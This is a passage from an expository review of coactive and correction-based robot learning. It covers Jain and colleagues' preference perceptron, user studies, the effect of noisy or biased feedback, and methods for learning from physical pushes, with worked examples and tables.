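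A more informative baseline would have learned from the same pairs as TPP by another method, such as the ranking support vector machine from Shivaswamy and Joachims's web-search work. Without that comparison, the experiments support learning from pairs over treating each answer as the best, but don't show that the perceptron update is a good way to learn from them.

### Which features did the work

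Jain and colleagues also ran TPP on the household tasks with one group of features at a time, again starting from zero weights. These are the nDCG@1 values.

| Features | Manipulation-centred | Environment-centred | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Arm posture | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Tilt and shaking of the object | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance to surfaces and goal | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
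| All features | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The object-to-object features, which pair attributes such as liquid and electronic, did worst, even on the tasks that Jain and colleagues chose to involve nearby objects and people. The tilt and shaking features alone came within 0.07 of the full set in every group. Jain and colleagues explain that a robot with only the object-to-object features can learn to move water away from a laptop but may still move jerkily or contort its arm.

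Another reason is probably that the robot learned each task separately here, while attributes are most useful for carrying a lesson from one object to another. When a laptop is the only fragile object in the scene, a general feature such as horizontal distance to the surroundings can largely replace them. Results for all the features except the object-to-object ones would help, but the published table only includes each group alone and all of them together.

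### New objects and new rooms

Jain and colleagues tested whether the robot could generalize by training it on some tasks and then giving it similar ones it hadn't seen. In some cases they changed only the object, such as from a bowl to a cup or from an egg carton to tomatoes. In others they rearranged the scene or moved the starting point, and in the hardest cases they changed both the object and the setup.

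The trained robot began with better rankings than an untrained one in all three conditions. Both improved with feedback and became equally good within the 20 rounds. Changing the object and the scene together was harder than changing either alone, and in the 2013 household tests a new scene was harder than a new object. This makes sense given the features, because a bowl of water and a cup of water can have the same attributes, while moving the laptop changes every distance.

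The untrained robot catches up, so prior training helps only in the early rounds. Those rounds matter most to users, though, because few people will correct the same task 20 times.

The researchers also compared TPP with Oracle-svm, a fully supervised ranker that learned from the expert's ratings on the training tasks. Oracle-svm ranked the motions for a new task once, without feedback. It started ahead of every other method, but TPP overtook it after about five rounds of feedback on the new task.

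Jain and colleagues describe learning from demonstration as a special case of Oracle-svm, in which the expert shows the best trajectory and doesn't label the rest. This overlooks that someone who wanted a new task done differently could demonstrate it, whereas Oracle-svm wasn't allowed to learn anything about the new task. TPP overtook Oracle-svm after five rounds of feedback, but that is no evidence of how TPP would compare with a robot given five demonstrations of the new task.

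### Stronger and weaker clicks

The test of the three kinds of re-ranking ran for up to 30 rounds on the checkout tasks. The robot learned most slowly when the user picked from random motions. Jain, Sharma and Saxena attribute this to a lower α.

The researchers could have used their ratings to estimate α, the fraction of the gap between the proposed motion and the best available one that a user's feedback closes. If the robot proposes a motion rated 2, the user clicks one rated 3, and the best available is rated 5, that fraction is a third. Averaging these fractions over all the clicks would have given a rough α for each kind of feedback. The papers rank the three kinds by how informative they should be and report that learning speed follows the same order, but give no values for α.

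### Students at the controls

In the user studies, undergraduates with no connection to the project trained the robots on ten tasks of varying difficulty. Five trained Baxter, re-ranking trajectories on a screen and moving the arm by hand. Two who already knew the Rviz display program trained PR2, correcting its waypoints on screen. All of them gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory. They then used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the trajectories produced by their own training and by other participants' training.

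The averages per task for the five Baxter users were:

| User | Re-rankings | Corrections by hand | Minutes | Rating of own result | Rating of others' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A typical task took about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes, or about a minute per piece of feedback, including the time spent watching motions. User 1, who had the strictest preferences and some early trouble with the system, was the slowest. In one example, the untrained robot planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, and after six pieces of feedback it carried the bowl around the person.

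Training was far faster than the regret bound guarantees, which is the best evidence that the method is practical. The quality of the results is less clear. Users stopped when they were satisfied, yet they rated their own results only 3.8 out of 5 on average. User 4 gave a 3.0, which suggests that this user may have given up instead, and giving up early also makes training look quick.

The last two columns differ by 0.6 points on average, ignoring which is larger. Jain and colleagues infer that preferences varied slightly between users. But users 1 and 4 preferred the motions other people had trained. When the signs are included, people rated their own results only 0.24 points higher on average, and a single user's ratings typically varied by about a point from task to task. Five people are too few to separate differences in taste from differences in patience or skill. The two PR2 users,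 who weren't told who had trained which motion, rated their own results and each other's almost identically.

Users needed about five pieces of feedback to improve on Oracle-svm, as in the tests on rated motions. But users 4 and 5 gave Oracle-svm low marks, possibly because their taste differed from that of the expert whose ratings trained it. The number five therefore depends partly on who supplied those ratings.

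Users chose re-ranking more often than moving the arm, and Jain and colleagues conjecture from this that re-ranking is easier. The counts don't establish this, because hand corrections became more common on the harder tasks, so people may have picked whichever method suited the problem. Nobody asked them how much effort each method took.

### What the reviewers thought

NeurIPS (then called NIPS) has published the reviews of the 2013 paper. The submitted version contained only the PR2 study, which one reviewer called "of limited significance with N = 2" and criticised for having no hypothesis. The reviewer also pointed out that the learning rule and regret bound came from earlier work, that the features took a lot of manual effort to design, and that the method assumed the robot knew its surroundings perfectly. On this view, the paper's contribution was its features, implementation and evaluation.

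The Cornell researchers replied that the user study was meant to show that people could give this kind of feedback to a robot arm at all. They also reported the larger Baxter study, which they had run in the meantime. The results list its ten tasks by difficulty, an order the researchers described as informal and based on experts' opinions.

Another reviewer doubted that the features would work on other robots. The Baxter results are a good answer, because the researchers used the same algorithm and features as on PR2. However, the two robots are fairly similar: each has two seven-joint arms, and features such as the elbow's position relative to the shoulder mean the same thing on both.

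Neither study included a group of users who demonstrated the motions. Jain and colleagues argue, plausibly, that improving a motion is easier than demonstrating one, but they didn't measure this. The studies show that coactive training can be done in minutes, though each had at most seven trainers, all of them students who judged the results themselves. It is unknown whether the same students could have finished sooner by guiding the arm through each motion once.

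### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Later researchers have compared kinds of feedback directly, but none of the studies below compares the Cornell method with demonstration. The closest comparison may still be the 2012 experiment by Akgun and colleagues, in which students did better at editing a slightly wrong skill than at demonstrating one from scratch, though they always did the editing last.

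Many studies compare demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, which resemble re-ranking. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) had people use two methods to teach a Fetch robot to reach for a target, then watch the robot carry out what it had learned. They demonstrated by steering the gripper from a keyboard. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), 15 people took part. One method used five demonstrations, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated user.

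People rated the robot that had learned partly from comparisons as better at the task, and they preferred to train it that way. However, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found no significant difference in ease of use (p = 0.297), even though people had trouble with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait, because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or more than 11 minutes for fifteen pairs. One person also found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

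Users of the Cornell robots also had to wait, because the robots showed their motions one after another. Jain and colleagues suggested showing several at once to save time. The Fetch result suggests that a click is not necessarily easy just because it takes little physical effort. Such assumptions are common, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the wide use of comparisons to their supposed ease relative to numerical scores.

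Demonstrations have a different weakness because people can't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study what people leave out when they demonstrate. Someone carrying coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at widely varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright. The researchers had the robot look for features that varied a lot between demonstrations, name them, and ask for more demonstrations that took them into account. With a real arm, people's extra demonstrations were more informative when the robot named these features.

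In their next paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) present a method that requires less from the person. The robot shows two motions that differ in the neglected feature, tells the person which feature to look at, and lets them choose. In simulation, this way of choosing pairs beat the standard one by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the choice of pairs and the explanation each made the robot significantly better at learning what people wanted, and each made the other more effective.

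Merker and colleagues describe choosing between motions as a low-effort way to teach, much as the Cornell group conjectured about re-ranking. But showing that a robot learns more from each choice doesn't prove that choosing is easier than correcting a single waypoint.

Whether people want to correct a motion seems to depend on how bad it is. The 2022 paper *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* compared a method that learns from all three kinds of feedback with several others. Two of the others let users correct just a segment of the robot's motion, but after two demonstrations those robots were still so far from the intended task that people ignored the option and kept demonstrating the whole task. A Cornell robot with zero weights could easily be just as far off, but its users could choose from the ranked list before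 they had to touch the arm.

An answer that takes less effort to give may also teach the robot less. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the user's weights further than either demonstrations or corrections. A comparison can involve any two motions, including two with different starting points, whereas a corrected motion always begins where the robot's own motion began. But the proof considers all the comparisons and corrections a person could ever give. It doesn't cover how much each answer teaches, which matters more when a person gives only about five answers per task, as in the Cornell studies.

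Researchers could measure α in an experiment if they knew the true score. In the user study for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), people were told how many points each colour of tile was worth, then steered an orange circle across the tiles. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons. Only the demonstrations were under time pressure, and they always came first, so the study didn't compare the two types of feedback fairly. But the same design would suit coactive learning well, because researchers could tell people how to score a knife's path, let them correct the robot, and then calculate α for every correction.

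## What goes wrong when improvements are noisy, biased or change too much

Users sometimes pick the wrong motion, favour whichever one they see first, or tip a cup while moving it away from a laptop. The preference perceptron can recover from occasional mistakes, but persistent mistakes can stop it from settling on good weights.

### Why a good ranking can be unstable

The main criticism of coactive learning on this point is that the algorithms that existed in 2013 can be unstable and ineffective when the feedback is very biased and noisy. Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, which both inventors of coactive learning helped to write.

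For example, suppose a search engine ranks two pages, A and B, and A is better. If A is on top and the user clicks it, the user's ranking matches the engine's, so the weights don't change. If the user clicks B by mistake, the weights move toward B. So while the ranking is right, every update moves the weights in the wrong direction.

Suppose a single weight determines the order of two results, with A on top when the weight is positive and B on top otherwise, and each update changes the weight by 1. When A is on top, the user mistakenly clicks B in 10 percent of rounds. When B is on top, the user finds and clicks A in 60 percent of rounds, and otherwise trusts the engine and accepts B. The weight starts at 0, rises to 1 at the first click on A, and returns to 0 at the next mistake. In the long run, A is on top in six rounds out of seven. More training doesn't improve this, because correct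 clicks on A when it is already on top don't change the weight. This result is consistent with the regret bound, because mistakes at a steady rate add slack to the bound at a steady rate.

Raman and colleagues address this by showing users a slightly perturbed ranking. A simple way to perturb it, which search researchers had already used to remove position bias from clicks, is to swap neighbouring results at random. Suppose the engine swaps A and B half the time and learns only from clicks on the lower one. When A is lower, users click it 60 percent of the time, which raises the weight. When B is lower, they click it 10 percent of the time, which lowers the weight. On average the weight rises by 0.25 per round, however high it already is. After 100 rounds it is about 25, and a single mistaken click no longer changes the ranking.

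But users now see the worse page on top half the time, compared with one round in seven before. Swapping the pages in only one round out of five would still raise the weight, by 0.04 per round, but it would show B on top slightly more often than the unstable version did. With only two pages, perturbation improves the weights but makes the lists worse while it runs. It makes more sense for a real search engine, which uses the same weights for every query and whose results get only slightly worse when two neighbours in a list of ten are swapped.

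Raman and colleagues proved bounds on the average regret of their perturbed algorithm that hold despite bias and noise. The algorithm substantially outperformed the existing methods on benchmark data and with users of a live search engine.

### Random swaps with a knife

The Cornell robots have the same weakness when users re-rank motions on a screen, because users who stop at the first better motion may never see the ones below it. Swapping the top two motions on the screen would delay the user by a few seconds and put nobody in danger.

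If the arm instead carries out its top-ranked motion straight away, a swap makes it carry out the motion it ranked second. Adjacent motions in the robot's list can also differ a lot in value to the customer. In the earlier list of five motions, the third and fourth had true scores of 0.60 and 0.95. For a robot with a knife, random swaps seem acceptable only in the simulator, or among motions that all keep a minimum distance set by an engineer. Even then, the engineer would want to switch the swaps off after training.

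Swaps also don't help with corrections made by hand, because there is no list to reorder. A customer who always grabs the robot's wrist and pulls it slightly toward themselves introduces a bias that swaps can't remove.

### Counting the expert's edits

Some users can make only small improvements. A person correcting a long motion might fix one waypoint at a time and stop when no single change seems worth the trouble, even if a completely different path would be much better. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the user close a fraction of the gap to the best answer, and require only that each edit raise the true score by at least κ. They also count the expert's edits instead of measuring regret.

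The four updates compared here all add the difference in features to the weights, but they multiply it by different amounts. The last column gives the guaranteed average number of edits per round after 10,000 rounds, when R and ‖w\*‖ are 1 and κ is 0.1.

| Update | Size of the step | Bound on edits per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1 | 2R‖w\*‖/(κ√T) | 0.2 |
| Cost-sensitive perceptron | The number of edits | 4R²‖w\*‖²/(κ²T) | 0.04 |
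| Passive-aggressive | Enough to reach a fixed margin | 4R²‖w\*‖²/(κ²√T) | 4 |
| Cost-sensitive passive-aggressive | Enough to reach a margin equal to the number of edits | 4R²‖w\*‖²/(κ²√T) | 4 |

A passive-aggressive update leaves the weights unchanged when the expert accepts the learner's answer. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that makes the expert's answer score higher than the learner's by the chosen margin. This may help because the ordinary perceptron can need several rounds to correct one mistake. In the knife example, the customer had to replace D with the nearly identical C up to three times.

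With a margin of 1, the passive-aggressive update fixes that mistake at once but overcorrects. After the customer's first correction, from A to B, the weights are about (2.3, −1.5). The robot later proposes D and the customer returns C, which differs from D only by 0.1 in shortness. To put C ahead by 1, the robot has to raise its weight on shortness to 10. It then prefers A, the shortest motion and the one closest to the customer. The customer's answer was accurate and the mistake had left them only 0.05 worse off, yet the next proposal is 0.45 worse than the best. If the customer returns C again, the robot goes back to C.

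Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the updates on four kinds of problem, with computer programs playing the experts:

- In path planning, the learner had to cross a seven-dimensional cube from one corner to the opposite one, which allows 5,040 shortest paths. The expert could reorder three moves at a time.
- In the travelling salesperson problem, the learner planned a tour of 20 points, and the expert improved it by removing two connections and rejoining the pieces.
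- A harder version had 40 points and four salespeople.
- In the web-search problem, the learner sorted pages that human judges had rated from 0 to 4, and the expert swapped neighbours whenever the lower page was better by at least two points.

The passive-aggressive updates did worst overall, although they often do well in ordinary classification. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that these updates fit the latest example too closely, which makes them very sensitive to noise in it. The cost-sensitive perceptron usually did best, but it did worse than the ordinary perceptron on the web-search data. The first few lists there needed very many swaps, which led to large updates that took a long time to undo. When the researchers gave the expert a random limit of 5 to 15 swaps per list, the cost-sensitive version did almost as well as the ordinary one.

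Noise also affects the two perceptrons differently in theory. If the expert misjudges the improvement in a round by ξ, the ordinary perceptron's bound increases by the average error divided by κ. With κ at 0.1 and an average error of 0.01, that allows one extra edit every ten rounds, however long training runs. In the cost-sensitive bound, each error is also multiplied by the number of edits in that round. A customer who struggles with the arm and makes ten clumsy changes would therefore have the most influence in the round where their answer is least reliable.

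The experts in these experiments were programs, which, unlike people, don't get tired and have access to the exact true score. An edit on a real arm could take two seconds or two minutes, and the experiments don't show how many edits a person would tolerate.

### Moving the cup and tipping it

A user can also improve a motion and still teach the robot something wrong. Suppose the robot carries a cup of water too close to a laptop, and the user moves the arm away by hand but turns the wrist slightly, which tips the cup. If the robot scores motions on three features, the correction changes clearance from the laptop by +0.3, shortness of the path by −0.2 and uprightness of the cup by −0.2.

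The user's true weights are (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the user's motion is better than the robot's, as coactive learning requires, by 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. But if the robot's weights start at zero, the update changes them to (0.3, −0.2, −0.2), and the robot now gives a motion a lower score for being more upright.

In the next round the robot has two motions with the same clearance and shortness.

| Motion | Features | True score | Score after one correction | Score after two |
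|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (0.8, 0.4, 0.9) | 1.45 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Tilted | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The robot picks the tilted motion and probably spills the water. If the user then returns the upright one, the robot adds (0, 0, 0.6) to its weights, which become (0.3, −0.2, 0.4). The upright motion then scores higher.

So the mistake requires one extra correction, and the regret bound still holds. It looks worse to the user, who told the robot to avoid the laptop and then saw it tip the cup.

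The perceptron treats the second correction as unrelated to the first, though a person watching would probably see them as two steps in one attempt. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), earlier methods for learning during a motion compared each correction with the robot's previous behaviour and ignored the connections between corrections. The paper proposes a method that learns from the sequence of corrections.

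### Updating one feature at a time

Another remedy is to assume that the user meant to change only one thing. Bajcsy and colleagues presented this idea at a 2018 conference, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller account. In their experiments, people push the arm while it moves, and the robot replans the motion after each push.

Ideally, the robot would work out how its best motion would change if it altered each weight slightly, then choose the weight whose effect most resembles the correction. That takes too long to compute during a motion, so the robot instead updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

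In the cup example, clearance changed most, so the weights become (0.3, 0, 0). These weights give the upright and tilted motions the same score, so they don't favor the tilted one. The one-feature rule also avoids giving shortness a negative weight, which the ordinary update did even though this user likes short paths.

The shortcut depends on scaling the features so that their changes are comparable, as Losey and colleagues do. It would work poorly with the Cornell features, whose sizes differ so much that the robot would learn about the laptop almost every time, even when the user was straightening the cup.

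Updating only the feature that changed most can also teach the robot the wrong thing. If the cup had tipped by 0.35 instead of 0.2, the correction would still have been an improvement, by 0.025. But uprightness would have changed most, so the robot would have learned only that cups should tilt. The regret proof doesn't cover this rule, because it assumes the robot adds the whole difference between the two motions.

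Losey and colleagues first compared the two update rules in simulation. The simulated person wanted the robot to carry a cup of coffee closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two robots behaved identically.

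Then 12 people corrected a real seven-joint arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Because the researchers had shown people the motion to aim for, they knew the true score and could measure how close the robot came to it.

When both the cup's height and angle were wrong, the one-feature robot learned weights significantly closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but significantly worse at learning the right height, probably because some downward pushes turned the cup more than they lowered it, and the robot then ignored the intended change in height. In both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction.

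People also thought that the one-feature robot understood their corrections better and gave them less to undo, though they knew how each robot learned, which may have influenced those ratings. There was no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed, and no overall difference in the regret of the motions the arm carried out. At least in tasks this short, the rule's benefit to what the robot learned was therefore clearer than any reduction in people's effort.

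### Corrections that no known feature explains

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the user wants to change. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot measures only its distance from the table. If the push happens to lower the arm slightly, the robot learns to stay near the table. The one-feature rule doesn't help, because distance from the table is the only feature it can update.

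*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the person's effort to try to detect these cases. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, they probably weren't trying to lower it, because there was an easier way to do that.

The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features, and compares it with the actual push:

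β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u_min‖²))

Here u is the list of k forces the person applied at the joints, and u_min is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features. Suppose k is 7 and ‖u‖², the squared size of the person's push, is 10. If ‖u_min‖² is 9, β is 3.5, and the robot's features explain the correction well. If ‖u_min‖² is 1, β is about 0.39, and the person probably wanted something the features don't capture.

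The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the correction. It makes a smaller update when that probability is low and ignores the correction when it is zero. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot calculates β separately for each feature.

To find typical values of β, the researchers recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm that carried a cup. Each person corrected a particular feature, such as the distance to the table or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the feature was included. When it was left out, the pushes still noticeably changed the robot's other features, so an ordinary update would have taught the robot something unintended.

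In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks, without knowing how the two learning methods worked. In each task, the cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). People also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't think it completed the task or understood their wishes any better.

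That last result makes sense because the cautious robot only avoids making things worse. If nothing in its list measures the angle of the cup, the person has to keep the cup upright by hand every time. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had set the probabilities using labelled examples of the same kinds of correction. A robot in a home would have no labels for the wishes its designers had overlooked.

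In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to full demonstrations. The robot estimates the user's weights and how confident it is that any weights could explain what the user did. They tested it on demonstrations from 12 people who moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table with a laptop in the way. When the robot's features included one for the laptop, a good demonstration gave high confidence in the right weights. Combining all the demonstrations lowered confidence slightly because some were poor.

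The 2020 paper also describes how a missing feature can look like clumsiness in the person's correction, especially when the robot has many other features that roughly fit the correction. Only a lot more feedback can distinguish the two, because each correction may fit some set of weights even when no single set fits them all.

Re-ranking makes this even harder, since a click takes the same effort whatever the user wants. The robot could look for contradictions instead. Suppose the customer at the checkout cares about the direction of the blade, which the robot doesn't measure. They choose B over A when the blade points away from them in B, and A over B when it points away in A. The two updates cancel out, and no weights on clearance and shortness can satisfy both choices. However, a distracted customer who clicked the wrong motion once would leave the same record.

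### Asking about features, and teaching new ones

Detecting a missing feature is still an open problem. An agent has to recognise when it can't represent what someone is trying to teach it. The report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the current challenges in learning from people. Its main example is a personal assistant built on a language model, so richer models evidently haven't solved the problem.

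Some newer methods ask the user questions. Merker and colleagues' robot, which names neglected features when it asks, recovered people's preferences significantly better than robots that asked at random or only collected more demonstrations. But it finds those features by how they vary between demonstrations, so it can only ask about features it already measures. It could ask the customer about the distance to the knife, but not about the direction of the blade if none of its features captures that.

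If the robot is missing a feature, the user can teach it the feature before teaching the weight. In one version, the user guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns to measure the feature from several such paths and adds it to its list of features. This takes more work than a single correction, and the user has to know that the feature is missing.

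*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses unintended changes by having the user move the objects instead of the robot. If the user slides the laptop away from the cup's path and the arm's motion stays the same, the clearance increases and the cup can't tip. That would have avoided the mistake in the cup example, but it wouldn't help a user teach the robot to hold the cup upright, because moving the laptop doesn't affect the cup's tilt.

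## Learning from pushes while the arm is moving

The Cornell users improved a motion in a preview or between runs, and the robot did better on its next proposal. A person sitting beside a moving arm may not want to wait for the next proposal. If the robot is carrying their coffee too high above the table, they can push the arm down, and they would like the mug to stay low the rest of the way. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) had an arm learn from such pushes during a task.

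Robots that work near people usually yield to a push without learning from it. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if springs and dampers connected it to its planned trajectory. It gives way when someone pushes and returns to the plan when they let go, so a person who wants it to carry a cup of coffee lower would have to hold it down until it reached the table. Bajcsy and colleagues keep impedance control but let each push change the planned trajectory.

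### From a push to a new plan

At every time step, the robot goes through this loop:

1. It drives its joints toward the planned trajectory, with more torque the further they are from it.
2. It measures the person's push as a torque at each joint.
3. It estimates the whole trajectory that the person wanted.
4. It compares the features of that trajectory with those of its plan, and updates its weights.
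5. It computes the best trajectory under the new weights, which becomes the plan.

The robot needs the third step because a push happens at one moment, while the score depends on the whole trajectory. It estimates the improved trajectory by deforming its plan:

improved trajectory = plan + μ A⁻¹ U

U holds the push at the current time step and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A determines how a change at one waypoint spreads to its neighbours, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the trajectory. The start and goal stay fixed.

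Pushing twice as hard deforms the plan twice as far, and the robot makes another update at every time step while the push lasts. The strength and duration of a push therefore affect how much the robot learns, whereas each correction by a Cornell user led to one update, however long the user took to make it.

For the last step, the robot uses a trajectory optimizer, so it isn't limited to a random sample of trajectories. Losey and colleagues have it replan from the original start, even though the arm has already moved part of the way. If each plan began at the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell by touch where the robot was trying to go.

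The robot could also follow the deformed trajectory without learning from it. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, with a person who wanted a cup kept away from a laptop and intervened whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path. The robot that learned avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The robot that only deformed its trajectory shifted its path a little with each push, and needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

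Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, develop a method that learns the trajectory directly instead of learning weights. They report that in the best case it matches the optimal response computed offline. An advantage of learning weights is that a correction can also affect later parts of the same motion. For example, if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also stay closer to the next.

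### Deriving the update from a model of the person

Jain and colleagues took their learning rule from coactive learning, while Bajcsy and colleagues derived nearly the same rule from a probabilistic model of the person pushing the arm.

They start with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's true weights, and each push is evidence about them. An exact solution would take far too long to compute while the arm is moving, so they simplify the problem in three ways. The robot plans as though it will know the true weights at the next time step, so it never moves just to find out what the person wants. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. It also reasons about the trajectory a person wants instead of the value of each push.

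These shortcuts raised regret only a little in a small simulation by Losey and colleagues. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalized regret was 0.62 with the shortcuts, compared with 0.55 for a solution that kept track of probabilities. However, that solution only had to choose between two possible values of a single weight.

Write y for the robot's plan, ȳ for the deformed trajectory and d for the difference in their features, φ(ȳ) − φ(y). For a person with weights w, the model makes the probability of wanting ȳ proportional to

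exp(w · φ(ȳ) − λ‖ȳ − y‖²)

Trajectories with higher scores are exponentially more likely, and λ penalizes large changes because pushing takes effort. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total of this quantity over every trajectory the person might have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total using the values near the plan, which gives

P(ȳ | y, w) ≈ exp(w · d − λ‖ȳ − y‖²)

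They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights w₀, with a bell-shaped distribution of variance η. After t pushes, taking logarithms and leaving out everything that doesn't depend on w, the most probable weights are those that maximize

w · (d₁ + … + d_t) − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2η)

The slope is zero when the sum of the differences equals (w − w₀)/η, so

w = w₀ + η(d₁ + … + d_t)

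Each push therefore adds ηd to the weights. With η equal to 1 and starting weights of zero, this is the preference perceptron. (The papers call η alpha, but it has nothing to do with the α of coactive learning.)

The step size η matters here, unlike in the perceptron, which starts from zero weights. In the experiments by Losey and colleagues, the robot starts with a weight on short paths and keeps it fixed. If η is small, people have to push for longer before their corrections outweigh this fixed weight, while if η is large, a single clumsy push can outweigh it.

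The approximation also removes a natural limit on learning. In the exact model, a push changes the weights less once they already account for it, but in the approximate model, each push with the same difference d changes them by the same amount, however many came before. This is probably harmless as long as the new plan suits the person, because they will stop pushing. If the optimizer can't find a suitable plan, the weights keep growing, as in the earlier example where the planner never found motion C.

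### What happens to the regret bound

Neither Bajcsy and colleagues nor Losey and colleagues state a regret bound. They assume that the person chooses better trajectories with exponentially higher probability, whereas coactive learning assumes that the person closes a fixed fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory. The derivation also treats pushes as independent once the weights are known, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* drops.

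Most of the perceptron's proof would still work if the robot updates all its weights. The proof requires the plan to score at least as high as the improved trajectory under the current weights, and an optimizer that always found the best trajectory would guarantee this. But real optimizers often find only a local optimum, so the requirement holds for a slight deformation and can fail for a large one. Starting from weights w₀ instead of zero adds at most

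2‖w₀‖‖w\*‖/(αηT)

to the bound on average regret, and this term shrinks faster than the others.

The resulting guarantee would be less useful than the original, though. The robot estimates the improved trajectory itself, so any mistake about what the person wanted adds to the slack. The bound would also cover the plans the robot made at each time step, not the motion the arm carried out, so a plan could be perfect even though the arm had already spilled the coffee.

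In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) study a similar method in which people correct the arm between runs. They claim that expected regret shrinks as 1/√N over N corrections, as long as the corrected trajectories have lower cost in expectation. This condition is slightly too weak. The corrections also have to close some fixed fraction of the cost gap to the best trajectory on average, because otherwise a person could make ever smaller improvements to a plan that stayed bad.

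Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, seek one guarantee for many kinds of feedback. They convert each correction into a loss that is lowest for the action the person seems to want, and assume that this action closes at least a fraction α of the gap. Total regret then grows no faster than √T/α if some set of weights fits almost all the corrections. But for coactive learning, their general argument only gives a limit proportional to T, which guarantees nothing, so they use the original proof instead. They tested on a simulated racecar driving through three homes, with computer programs as teachers, so their results provide no evidence on how large α is when a person pushes an arm.

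### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people and a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. All ten had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot before. They corrected the arm in three tasks, each with a different fault:

- The robot tilted the cup it was carrying.
- It carried the cup too high above the table.
- It carried the cup over a laptop.

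Each motion lasted 15 seconds. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that only yielded to pushes, and the researchers varied which robot came first. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the target motion and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

With the learning robot, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the motions came closer to the target. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The reported statistics seem to treat the 120 attempts as separate observations, although they came from only ten people, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. But the questionnaire, which counted each person once per robot, also showed large differences. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

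| Rating | Yielding robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked as a partner | 1.80 | 4.80 |

People did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This might have happened when the weight on the laptop grew so large that the optimizer no longer produced a route over it. Such a sudden change of plan would be more serious if the arm were holding a knife instead of a cup.

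The comparison shows only that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. The yielding robot was certain to return to its faulty plan, so people had to keep pushing until the end. A robot that followed the deformed trajectory would have been a stronger baseline, but Losey and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation.

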